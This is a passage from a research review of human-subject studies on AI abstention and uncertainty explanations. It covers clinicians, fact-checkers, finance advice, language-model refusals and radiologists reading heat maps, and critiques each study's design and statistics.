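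The AI system was fictitious, so the researchers could control its suggestions. On the clear phrases, every participant saw the right answer. On the ambiguous phrases, one group saw right suggestions and labelled 76% of the phrases correctly, while a group that saw wrong suggestions labelled 42% correctly. When the system abstained, participants labelled 69% correctly.

Compared with abstention, right suggestions therefore changed the score by +7 points and wrong ones by −27. The same calculation as before gives a break-even point of about 79%, but the 7-point gain was not statistically significant, and the true gain could easily be larger or smaller.

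These thresholds matter because ordinary abstention mechanisms often withhold correct answers. With Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier, about three-quarters of the withheld answers were correct. A designer using that classifier should show these answers if people reacted as they did to the Serengeti images, but hide them if people reacted as they did to the shoppers' phrases. This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which is not true in a hospital.

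Papenmeier and colleagues had no group that worked without the system, so their study can't show whether the notice of abstention changed anything. The 69% may be how well people label ambiguous phrases unaided.

It does show that people often don't notice when a suggestion influences them. In the group that saw wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions had not influenced them. Some of them may have been right, but on these phrases the group scored far below the one that saw no suggestions. Asking experts whether an explanation influenced them would probably be no more reliable.

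Participants also rated the system's performance on a seven-point scale. The averages were 6.00 with right suggestions, 5.89 with abstention and 5.75 with wrong suggestions, and the differences were not significant. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness were also similar across groups. The researchers conclude that a system can abstain without losing credibility. This is weak evidence, because ratings did not fall significantly even when the system gave ten wrong suggestions. If participants couldn't recognise bad advice, their ratings of a system that sometimes withheld advice are hard to interpret.

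### Clinicians who see only some of the predictions

Labelling phrases and spotting zebras require no professional training. Jabbour and colleagues ran the largest test of abstention without explanation with domain experts, recruiting 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Almost all practised hospital medicine, and their median experience was five years. About three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, who train for less time than physicians.

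Each clinician reviewed the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination of these conditions, or none. The clinician then chose which treatments to give: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD.

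The system could therefore abstain on part of a case. For example, a clinician might see a score of 85 for pneumonia, a score of 20 for COPD, and "the model defers to you" in place of a score for heart failure. Partial abstention was not possible in the Serengeti experiment, because each image had only one prediction to show or hide.

The clinicians saw three patients without AI, then six with AI. Three of those six had at least one prediction that was mostly wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions and 134 to see the system abstain on the bad ones.

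The researchers used an oracle to choose which predictions to hide: the patients' true diagnoses, which at least four physicians had established by reviewing each patient's records. No real system has this information, but using it separates people's reactions to abstention from the quality of the abstention mechanism. It also creates unusually favourable conditions for abstaining, since only 10% of the 28 withheld predictions were right, compared with break-even points of 63% and 79% in the lay experiments.

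For the conditions affected by those 28 predictions, the results were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The missed-treatment rate is the share of patients with a condition whose clinician did not choose the standard treatment for it. The unneeded-treatment rate is the share of patients without the condition whose clinician chose that treatment.

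Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by ten percentage points when they saw mostly wrong predictions, and hiding those predictions raised it by eight. A revised version of the paper, retitled *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, reports the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 63% to 53% and rising to 62% when the predictions were hidden.

When the system abstained, missed treatments rose from 31% without AI to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues argue that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients, so care could be worse even if overall accuracy is similar.

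The study's preregistered primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy, not missed treatments. Its scoring of treatments is also stricter than clinical practice. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of having pneumonia may reasonably prescribe antibiotics as a precaution, but the study counts this as an error if the patient turns out not to have it.

### What the clinician study randomised

The finding about missed treatments depends on comparing cases where the AI abstained with cases without AI, which always came first. By the fourth patient, clinicians had got used to the format, read an introduction to the AI and perhaps grown tired. Any of these could have changed their decisions. The researchers randomised only whether clinicians saw the bad predictions or a notice of deferral.

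Missed treatments were 42% when the bad predictions were withheld and 41% when they were shown, which is practically no change. Unneeded treatments were 41% when the predictions were withheld, compared with 55% when they were shown. Hiding bad predictions therefore seems to have reduced unnecessary treatment without affecting missed treatment. However, the researchers tested each AI group against the cases without AI, and did not report a significance test between the two AI groups.

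The rate of missed treatments was about ten points higher in both AI groups than in the cases without AI. Wrong predictions may have caused the increase in one group, and deferral notices may have caused it in the other. Something common to both groups, such as fatigue or the presence of an AI tool, may also have caused at least part of it.

Fatigue does not obviously explain the missed treatments. If tired clinicians had ticked fewer treatments overall, unneeded treatments should also have fallen when the system abstained, but they stayed at about 40%. For conditions the system mostly predicted correctly, clinicians missed fewer treatments in later cases than in earlier ones, although the good advice could have hidden a decline. A study could settle the question by mixing cases with and without AI in random order, or by giving a third group no AI for all nine patients.

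A smaller flaw was that some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without AI and then with it. The researchers repeated the analysis without the second viewings and found no effect on the results.

### Why a notice might make clinicians miss a condition

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two causes for the increase in missed treatments, one of which is that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent. The study tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians to select a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they saw any deferrals. But they may have forgotten this by the time they were reading a chart.

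The other possible cause is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes easily to mind. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, the clinician may think mostly about pneumonia. This can happen even when the clinician understands what a deferral means.

If clinicians misread the deferral, a stated reason might correct them. If the problem is availability, almost any prominent message about heart failure might bring it back to mind, and "Please assess heart failure yourself" could work as well as a carefully calculated explanation. An experiment that compared a true reason only with the current short notice could not distinguish these effects.

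The effect of abstention also differed between groups of clinicians, although the study was too small to test these differences. Among physicians, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI, 52% with the bad predictions and 54% with abstention. Among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, it was 66%, 48% and 61%. Withholding the predictions recovered little of the lost accuracy among physicians but most of it among the physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less training. If that difference is real, studies of people with less training could overstate how much abstention helps specialists.

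Previous use of decision-support tools seemed to matter too. When the system abstained, clinicians who had never used such a tool missed treatments 13 percentage points more often than they did without AI, while those who had used one missed them only 2 points more often. Part of the difference arises because the experienced group already missed more treatments without AI (35% compared with 30%). Its members were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Experience may teach people how to interpret an abstention, but the study can't separate the effect of experience from these other differences.

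The figures above cover only the 28 predictions the system could withhold. Clinicians in both AI groups saw the other 107, which were mostly right. For those 107, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group that also saw deferrals. Weighting the two sets by size gives overall treatment accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with all predictions shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. Abstention therefore raised overall accuracy by only about two points over showing everything, even with an oracle choosing what to hide.

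### How abstaining affects later advice

Seeing a system abstain might also change how an expert treats the answers it does show. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement.

The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed 455 after excluding those who failed bot, attention or comprehension checks. Each participant made eight decisions. They chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice. In the abstention group, the adviser displayed "No advice available." instead of advice on two of the middle four decisions. In the other group, it advised every time. The researchers measured whether participants accepted the advice on the last two decisions, when the adviser always recommended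 an option different from the participant's initial choice.

When the adviser had sometimes abstained, self-rated experts accepted its later advice more often, and other participants accepted it less often. The researchers classified the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest as experts. Their acceptance rate was 53.3% when the adviser had sometimes abstained and 38.2% when it had always advised. Among the other 340 participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the decrease among the 340 was not significant by itself.

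The experts in this experiment were people who thought they were good with money. Wolczynski and colleagues state that the label doesn't imply professional qualifications. They also found that participants' accuracy before seeing advice did not predict how abstention affected them. The experiment is therefore evidence about confident people, who may or may not resemble radiologists or auditors.

Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice. When their first choice was wrong, acceptance was 60.6% in the abstention group and 56.7% in the other group before the researchers varied the advice. Afterwards, it rose to 67.2% in the abstention group and fell to 41.4% in the group that always received advice. These percentages come from 182 decisions, so they are imprecise.

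The researchers' explanation is that evaluating advice tires people who already have an opinion, and occasional abstention gives them a rest. Self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the adviser sometimes abstained, at 2.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Other participants reported 2.81 in both groups. But in the researchers' model, lower burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. They also measured burden after all the decisions, so the ratings could partly reflect how people felt about the advice they had accepted or rejected.

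The experiment may also have measured the harm of unnecessary contradiction as much as the benefit of abstaining. Each question had two good options. Where the abstaining adviser stayed silent, the always-advising one recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, so participants who had already chosen well were told to switch for no benefit. Two pieces of pointless advice might make a confident person stop listening. The researchers found no sign that participants who encountered more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they could check this only among the self-rated experts in one group.

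### Accepting advice and finding errors

More acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good. All the advice in this experiment was sound, so participants had no AI errors to find and could not over-rely on the adviser. The study cannot show whether abstention makes people better at judging advice or just more willing to take it.

In the thousand-case example, the system displayed 800 answers, of which 70 were wrong. Suppose that each case has two possible answers and that an expert, deciding first on her own, is wrong 20% of the time, with errors unrelated to the system's. She would disagree with a right answer in 146 cases and with a wrong answer in 56. If she became 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the system's answer when they disagreed, she would correct about 22 more of her own errors and adopt eight or nine more of the system's. Her overall accuracy would improve,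 but she would catch fewer of the system's errors.

That calculation assumes she is equally willing to accept right and wrong advice. In an exploratory analysis, Wolczynski and colleagues examined whether acceptance became more selective. Abstention multiplied the odds that self-rated experts would accept advice by about 2.6 when their first choice was wrong and by about 1.6 when it was already good. The researchers take this as a sign that the extra acceptance occurred mainly where it was useful. But neither increase was significant at the 5% level, and the estimates are too uncertain to conclude that the two increases differ.

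Abstention had a significantly more positive effect on the accuracy of final answers for self-rated experts than for everyone else (p = 0.036). This compares the effect in the two groups and does not show how many percentage points the experts improved by. Because the adviser never recommended a bad option, anyone who accepted more of its advice after a wrong first choice was bound to finish with more right answers. The result would have been much more informative if some of the advice had been wrong.

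The experiment gave participants no reason for individual abstentions, but its instructions described an adviser that made recommendations when its input would be beneficial. In fact, the researchers chose the abstentions at random to study the effect of abstaining separately from any particular mechanism. A participant who believed the instructions could reasonably have read "No advice available" as a sign that their choice was fine, even when it was poor.

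## Experiments that add a reason for the refusal or the low confidence

In the personal finance experiment, participants saw only "No advice available" and had to guess why. Two experiments from 2026 gave a reason, but neither tested quite the situation an expert faces when a system abstains. One showed people every answer with an uncertainty explanation, which described why the system was more or less certain of it. The other withheld answers and sometimes explained why, but it recorded how people rated the answers they saw, not what they would have done with them. Both recruited lay participants online. There is little evidence partly because, as Wolczynski and colleagues point out, research on AI advice has assumed that the system advises on every decision.

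### Explaining doubt to people who check facts

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to imagine that their job was to publish verdicts on whether claims were true. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict ("true" or "false"), a certainty score, and two short documents that the participant could click to open. Participants had five minutes to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research".

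Each participant also saw one of three kinds of text on the screen, and the kind stayed the same throughout. Seventy people read an uncertainty explanation, which quoted three parts of the evidence and stated whether each raised or lowered the model's certainty. The researchers generated these explanations with CLUE, the method that looks for conflicting and agreeing phrases, and then edited them lightly by hand. Another 69 read a verdict explanation, which used the same documents to argue for the model's verdict. The last 69 read only a restatement of the verdict and score.

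The model was right on four claims and wrong on four. In each set of four, its certainty was above 50% on two claims and below 50% on the other two.

| Share of predictions that people used | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong predictions | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
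| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

People used right predictions about twice as often as wrong ones, so they could tell them apart fairly well. But the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they used predictions (p = .164), or on the difference in use between right and wrong ones (p = .91). If the correct choice is to use a right prediction and do more research on a wrong one, the three groups chose correctly 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% of the time.

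The group that read uncertainty explanations had the lowest overreliance, at 32.1%, but it also relied on slightly fewer correct predictions than the group with no explanation. We would expect this if the explanations made people a little more cautious about every prediction without helping them see which ones were wrong.

"Do more research" is also a loose measure of error detection, because a participant might choose it when the verdict looks wrong or when the evidence looks thin. In a follow-up question, Warren and colleagues asked participants for their reason, with "The AI is incorrect" as one option, but they don't report the answers. Participants didn't have to identify the mistake or supply the right verdict, so the experiment did not measure localisation or correction.

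The researchers originally planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, which would have shown whether people reached the right answer. They dropped this question after pilot sessions in which three people thought aloud. With the documents in front of them and no time limit, participants often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdicts and explanations. Changing the question drew attention back to the AI, but it also made the experiment less like the situation of many experts, who can examine the evidence themselves and have to reach their own conclusion.

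### What the explanations contained

One of the claims was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model's verdict was "false", which was right, and its certainty was 31%. The uncertainty explanation gave three reasons for this score:

- A headline in the evidence denies that a professor said windmills would "never generate" the energy invested in them. This contradicts the claim, which raises certainty.
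- The phrase "will 'never generate' the energy invested" agrees with the claim, which lowers certainty.
- The phrase "expended to" in the evidence matches "invested in building" in the claim, which also lowers certainty.

The first two reasons quote the same headline, but the second leaves out the denial at the start, so the quoted text supports the claim instead of opposing it. The third reason is only that both texts mention the energy used in construction, which has no bearing on whether the windmill generates that much energy.

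The evidence also states that a windmill on a good site can take three years or less to generate the energy that was put into it, which largely settles the matter. The verdict explanation quotes this fact, but the uncertainty explanation leaves it out. Sun (2026), who co-authored the experiment, acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such fragments may omit context that people consider important.

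The windmill explanation may still be faithful, since superficial matches between words could well have made the model less certain. But it is hard to act on. A reader who takes the reasons at face value will count two against the verdict and one for it, and do more research, while a reader who sees that the two reasons for doubt are bad will trust the verdict more.

The score is also confusing. The researchers based it on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over "true", "false" and "not enough information", so a low score doesn't mean that the model gave the opposite verdict a higher probability. But the instructions described the score as the system's confidence that its verdict was correct. Someone who read them and saw a verdict of "false" with a score of 31% could reasonably conclude that "true", if it was the only alternative, was more likely to be right.

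Some explanations did not account for the score, so a participant could not have learned from them why it was low or high. The model was only 35% certain that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories, yet all three reasons raised its certainty. It was 73% certain that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, but all three reasons lowered its certainty.

The researchers published the full text of every explanation, so readers can count how many reasons lowered the model's certainty on each claim.

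| Subject of the claim | Verdict | Certainty | Reasons that lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for gun buyers | Right | 76% | 0 of 3 |
| A satanic hotel in Texas | Right | 67% | 2 of 3 |
| Calories in a scone | Right | 35% | 0 of 3 |
| Energy from windmills | Right | 31% | 2 of 3 |
| Woodland in Lagan Valley | Wrong | 78% | 3 of 3 |
| Microplastics in tea bags | Wrong | 73% | 3 of 3 |
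| College students' top issue | Wrong | 49% | 2 of 3 |
| Ronaldo's armband | Wrong | 29% | 3 of 3 |

The certainty score could not help participants find the errors, because the researchers designed it to be unrelated to whether the verdict was right. The reasons were a better guide, since 11 of the 12 given for wrong verdicts lowered certainty, compared with four of the 12 given for right ones. A participant who relied only on the reasons, doing more research whenever most of them lowered certainty, would have chosen correctly on six of the eight claims (75%). Participants who read these explanations and also had the evidence chose correctly 69.6% of the time.

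Eight hand-picked claims are far too few to show that the pattern would hold elsewhere, and participants could not have known about it in advance. Still, the pattern is evidence against the simplest account of the null result, that the explanations contained nothing useful.

The tea bag example shows how an uncertainty explanation might help. One document answers the question of whether tea bags contain plastic with "Yes, but not all tea bags", then adds that the vast majority of brands use mesh bags that are partly plastic. The uncertainty explanation quotes "not all tea bags", which is enough to show that the verdict is wrong. The verdict explanation starts its quotation one sentence later and cites the "vast majority" as support for the verdict. Evidence against the answer helps explain the model's doubts, but it weakens an explanation meant to justify that answer.

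People accepted wrong verdicts about seven percentage points less often with uncertainty explanations than with verdict explanations, as we would expect if this mattered in practice. But a rough 95% interval, which treats every decision as independent, runs from about 15 points less to one point more. The difference could easily be due to chance, particularly as it is the largest of the three differences between groups. Warren and colleagues report only averages over several claims, so we can't check whether the tea bags contributed to it.

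### Why the explanations made so little difference

The most likely reason is that everyone could read the evidence. Among people with no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% of those with uncertainty explanations and 57% of those with verdict explanations. Someone who reads "not all tea bags" in a short document can notice the phrase without an explanation.

The experiment therefore compared explanations plus evidence with evidence alone, and people without explanations seem to have compensated by reading more. The result might be different if the evidence were a patient's records from the past ten years, or if it were harder to reach. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to click links to see outside sources, and they did so only 22% to 28% of the time.

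The explanations may have saved people effort, since those who had them read less and decided about as well. The paper doesn't compare how long the groups took, so this is unconfirmed. Reading less is a benefit only when the explanation selects the right passages. A professional fact-checker who relied on the windmill explanation and skipped the documents would have missed the fact about three years.

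People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, and the researchers measured trust at the end, so the results can't show which came first. But they suggest that the people least inclined to doubt the system are the most likely to skip the evidence.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers planned to recruit about 207 participants, which would give them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Overreliance was 3.4 percentage points lower with uncertainty explanations than with no explanation. By the same rough calculation as before, the true effect could range from 11 points less overreliance to about five points more. A cut of 11 points would remove nearly a third of the overreliance, which most designers would want. An experiment of this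 size would probably also miss an improvement of five points, as in the thousand-case example.

All participants saw the same four wrong predictions, so one unusual claim would account for a quarter of the data on overreliance. Adding participants, even thousands, would make the result more precise for those four claims but would not show whether it applies to others.

Making certainty unrelated to correctness let the researchers separate the effects of the two, but it also had a drawback. When a system's scores are informative, low certainty goes with more errors, so an explanation that made people take a low score seriously would help them. In this study, it would have made them reject right and wrong verdicts alike. People with no explanation responded most to the score, using predictions 21 percentage points more often when certainty was high than when it was low. The gap was 16 points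 with verdict explanations and 12 with uncertainty explanations. This pattern wasn't statistically significant (p = .75), but it is the opposite of what a designer would want from an explanation of the score.

Participants nevertheless found the explanations more helpful than the bare restatement. On a five-point scale, they rated uncertainty explanations 3.80 and verdict explanations 3.88, compared with 3.32 for the restatement. Both differences were significant, although decisions were no better. Comments were more mixed. One person found some of the AI's output "very contradictory and confused", while another said the explanations made it possible to "spot errors in the AI's logic".

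Uncertainty explanations did not make people less confident in their own choices either. When the AI was wrong, their confidence averaged 5.76 on a seven-point scale with uncertainty explanations and 5.70 with none.

### How to word a refusal

In this experiment the system always gave a verdict. Studies of language models that decline to answer have mostly measured how people feel about the refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief denials with no justification more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people had a better opinion of refusals with explanations than of direct refusals, but still preferred the model to do what they had asked.

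As Nahar and colleagues describe them, these findings concern people's opinions of the refusal, and it isn't surprising that a curt refusal annoys people. The findings don't show whether the explanation helped anyone reach a correct answer.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, came closer to measuring errors. They studied answers that began with a first-person expression of doubt. Nahar and colleagues report that these expressions reduced people's confidence in the model and their reliance on it, and Warren and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such wording reduces overreliance.

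The phrase "I'm not sure, but" expresses doubt without giving a reason. Like a bare notice of deferral, it is a baseline that explanations have to outperform. The fact-checking experiment partly had such a baseline, because all three groups saw the certainty score.

### Refusals with and without a reason

Nahar and colleagues ran the most direct test of giving a reason when a system withholds its answer. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance, with responses the researchers had prepared in advance using two language models. Some answers were true and others false, and four of the five groups saw a few refusals.

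The refusals were rare (two of the 18) or frequent (four of the 18). Half of the groups that saw them read only "I'm unable to answer that question", or the same sentence with "I am". The others also read a reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response, and how accurate each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

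| | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Accuracy rating: true minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 0.92 |
| Rare, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 0.80 |
| Rare, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 0.84 |
| Frequent, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Frequent, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 0.75 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, the increase was 0.18 points and not significant. Even with a reason, rare refusals scored more than a point below false answers, although participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on ratings like these may teach the models to guess instead of abstaining.

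The researchers rotated the two reasons across the questions regardless of what was asked, so "I found conflicting information" did not mean that the information conflicted. These were in effect placebo explanations. The gain of 0.68 points therefore measures how much people like being given any reason at all. It gives a sense of how far ratings could rise in a study of real explanations even if the explanations were worthless.

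Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for a system that refuses too often. That may be right, but the people who saw frequent refusals also read each of the two reasons twice, while those who saw rare refusals read each one once. The frequent-refusal group may have lost patience with the repeated stock phrases. Reasons that differed from case to case, such as a missing blood test for one patient and a blurred scan for another, might work better when refusals are frequent. This matters because selective prediction can easily withhold one answer in five, about as often as the system refused in the frequent-refusal group.

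At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Although people disliked the individual refusals, these ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups. Papenmeier and colleagues had found much the same with their shopping assistant.

### Whether people could tell true answers from false ones

The accuracy ratings are the result most relevant to finding errors. People in every group rated true answers higher than false ones, by between 0.75 and 0.92 points, and this difference did not vary significantly between groups (p = .68). Giving a reason for the refusals increased the difference by 0.04 points when refusals were rare and reduced it by 0.06 when they were frequent. Both changes are close to zero, but by a rough calculation the true effect could be about a quarter of a point in either direction.

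Participants weren't very good at recognising the false answers. They rated them between 3.05 and 3.16 on average, near the middle of the scale, which suggests they were unsure. They only gave ratings, so we can't tell how many would have acted on a false answer, and they didn't have to correct any.

Nahar and colleagues also asked whether people would think more highly of a system's answers if it sometimes refused, since an adviser who admits ignorance on some questions may seem more credible on the rest. They found no sign of this. Accuracy ratings were similar across all five groups, for both true and false answers, and so were participants' estimates of the AI's confidence in its answers.

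They interpret this as a sign that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. But the refusals in this experiment showed no discernment, because they fell on questions at random. A system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong should make fewer errors in the answers it does show. Here, exactly half of the answers were false in every group, including those with refusals, so participants who gave the refusing systems no extra credit were right.

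The random order of the questions also weakened the test. When two refusals are placed at random among 18 responses, any given answer has a one-in-three chance of coming before both. In the groups with rare refusals, people therefore rated about a third of the answers before they knew that the system could refuse. With four refusals, the figure is one in five. These early ratings diluted any effect that the refusals and their reasons had on later answers.

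Participants who scored higher on a short questionnaire about need for cognitive closure, the desire for a definite answer and dislike of ambiguity, were somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. People well below the average on this scale rated true answers 0.93 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.72 points for people well above it. Those with a high need for closure also preferred the system that never refused.

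None of this tests whether a true reason for abstaining would improve people's judgement of other answers. Such a test would need reasons that follow a pattern people could learn, such as the AI repeatedly having trouble with poor scans. These reasons were assigned without regard to the question, so participants could not have used them to find a false answer.

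## Small studies and interviews with domain experts

The participants in the previous experiments were laypeople, so they had no professional training to help them judge the model's reasons. A few small studies have shown explanations of uncertainty to clinicians, but none used a system that abstained. Interviews and surveys provide more evidence about what experts want, which may differ from what helps them.

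### Five experts and nine blood cells

Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts to assess a model that sorts images of blood cells into eight types. For each of nine images, the experts saw the model's prediction and an uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw an explanation from egRUE, the method that divides a model's uncertainty among its inputs, and said whether it raised, lowered or did not change their confidence in the prediction, and why.

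For images, an egRUE explanation is a heat map of the regions that contribute most to the uncertainty. In one image that the model misclassified, the map highlighted the nucleus, whose indented shape is typical of an immature granulocyte, a young white blood cell, and unusual for a mature neutrophil. An expert who noticed this could work out the correct cell type, although a blood specialist would probably have looked at the nucleus anyway.

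The nine images included three of each of these kinds:

| Prediction | Uncertainty score | Experts' confidence after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | Tended to rise |
| Wrong | High | Tended to fall |
| Wrong | Low | Mixed, with a rise in 4 of 15 responses |

Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overreliance. But half of those 30 responses were about images with a low uncertainty score, where the score was misleading. If most of the 12 agreements were on these images, the experts may have been using the score sensibly. No group saw the predictions without scores, so the study can't show whether the scores reduced overreliance.

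In all four responses where confidence rose on a wrong, low-uncertainty prediction, the experts said the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. Perhaps an expert who was unsure about a nucleus saw that it had also added to the model's uncertainty, decided that the model was assessing the cell sensibly, and trusted its answer more. But a model's answer can be wrong even when its uncertainty comes from the same feature as the expert's. Each expert saw only three images of this kind, so the four responses came from at least two experts, though all four could have been about the same image.

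The study had no control group, so we don't know how much the explanations contributed to the changes in confidence. Looking at a cell a second time can change someone's mind, and asking whether an explanation affected their confidence may encourage them to report that it did. A control group could have seen a heat map that highlighted a random area of the same size.

The explanation also always came after the score and the first rating, so the study can't show how experts would respond if they saw everything at once. Wang and colleagues do not report randomising the order of the images. The model was wrong on six of the nine images, far more often than a useful system would be, and experts who noticed this might have become less confident in later predictions whatever the explanation showed.

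Finally, the experts did not have to name the right cell type. Someone who correctly rejects one of eight types still has seven to choose from, so the study provides no evidence about error correction. It also provides only weak evidence about error detection, because a person can become less confident in a wrong prediction and still accept it.

The five participants' responses show that clinicians can accept a wrong prediction even when they see an uncertainty score, and that an explanation of uncertainty can make them trust a wrong prediction more. Five people are too few to show how often either happens. Even if we treat the 30 responses as independent, which they were not, a 95% interval for the 40% rate of agreement runs from about 25% to 58%. According to the paper's abstract, egRUE's explanations improve calibrated trust, meaning trust that is higher when the model is right. The first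 two rows of the table are consistent with that claim, but a study of this size and design can't establish it.

### Ten radiologists and a hidden prediction

In *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection*, Trombley, Gulum and colleagues (2022) measured whether experts' own decisions improved. Ten board-certified radiologists looked at prostate MRI images and decided whether each contained a lesion. Most images came with a heat map of the areas that had influenced a model's classification, but the radiologists never saw the classification itself.

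Hiding the classification makes the study resemble one of a system that withholds its answer. However, "uncertainty-based explanation" here refers to uncertainty about the explanation itself. The heat maps explained predictions, and four of the six methods also estimated how reliable the map was. For example, one method showed several versions of the map, from the most reliable pixels to the least. A radiologist can see from this which parts of the explanation to doubt, but not why the model might be unsure about the patient.

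Each radiologist saw 24 images with a heat map, four for each method, and five images without a heat map. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported lesions that are real with the share of real lesions that the radiologist reports. A perfect score is 100.

| What the radiologist saw | F1 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 58.8 | 46.2 to 64.3 |
| Image and heat map | 63.9 | 53.5 to 68.4 |
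| Image, heat map and reliability of the map | 66.8 | 62.2 to 74.4 |

The average improvement with the uncertainty-based methods was 8 points. The abstract's figure of "up to 20%" is for BayLIME, the best of the four, which each radiologist used on only four images. Picking the best result from several small samples tends to exaggerate an effect.

The five images without a heat map may also have been harder than the other 24. This problem would not have arisen if half of the radiologists had seen each image with a heat map and the other half had seen it without one.

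The heat maps may also have improved the radiologists' scores just by revealing the model's hidden classification, since a bright patch could suggest that the model had detected a lesion. The model detected 85% of lesions and correctly cleared 88% of images without one. At those rates, its own F1 score would be about 86 if half of the images contained a lesion and 77 if a quarter did, so it may have been better at this task than the radiologists were with its help. The radiologists also had less information to work with, because the researchers left out other types of MRI image they normally use.

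This would be much less useful when a system abstains. The researchers chose images at random from the test set, so the model was right about most of them. The model would be wrong more often on cases where the system abstains, so a heat map that revealed its prediction could lead experts to make the same errors.

Some radiologists reported finding a small lesion they had missed before looking at the heat map. An explanation can help in this way by directing an expert to something they can then check. But the radiologists also complained that the maps often highlighted prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate, instead of the lesion.

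*Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024) reports the same ratings for the uncertainty-based methods and adds results for five ordinary heat-map methods. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence about the uncertainty-based methods.

Both papers suggest that radiologists gave higher ratings to the explanations that helped them, but the evidence is mixed. Radiologists rated DeepLIFT, one of the ordinary methods, the most useful, and it improved their accuracy the most. They rated SHAP the least useful, yet it also improved their diagnoses, while SmoothGrad made them worse. Among the uncertainty-based methods, BayLIME helped radiologists the most, although they liked its visual style the least. They preferred the style of CXPlain, which increased the share of lesions they found but highlighted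 many irrelevant areas.

The ratings may also come from fewer people than the study recruited. All 12 average ratings of the uncertainty-based methods for understanding, confidence and justification are multiples of one-seventh, truncated to two decimals. For example, 3.28 is 23/7 and 3.71 is 26/7. Seven people giving one whole-number rating each could produce these averages, but ten could not.

### Raters who were not domain experts

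Two studies of explanation methods from earlier in this report also involved people, but neither recruited experts in the subject of the predictions.

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) tested the CLUE method on machine learning practitioners, using data about law students and criminal defendants. Each participant saw one case on which the model was uncertain and one on which it was certain, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a new case. The certain case came either from CLUE, which generated it by altering the uncertain one, or from one of three alternatives.

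| Source of the certain example | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| Local sensitivity, a simpler method | 52.8% |

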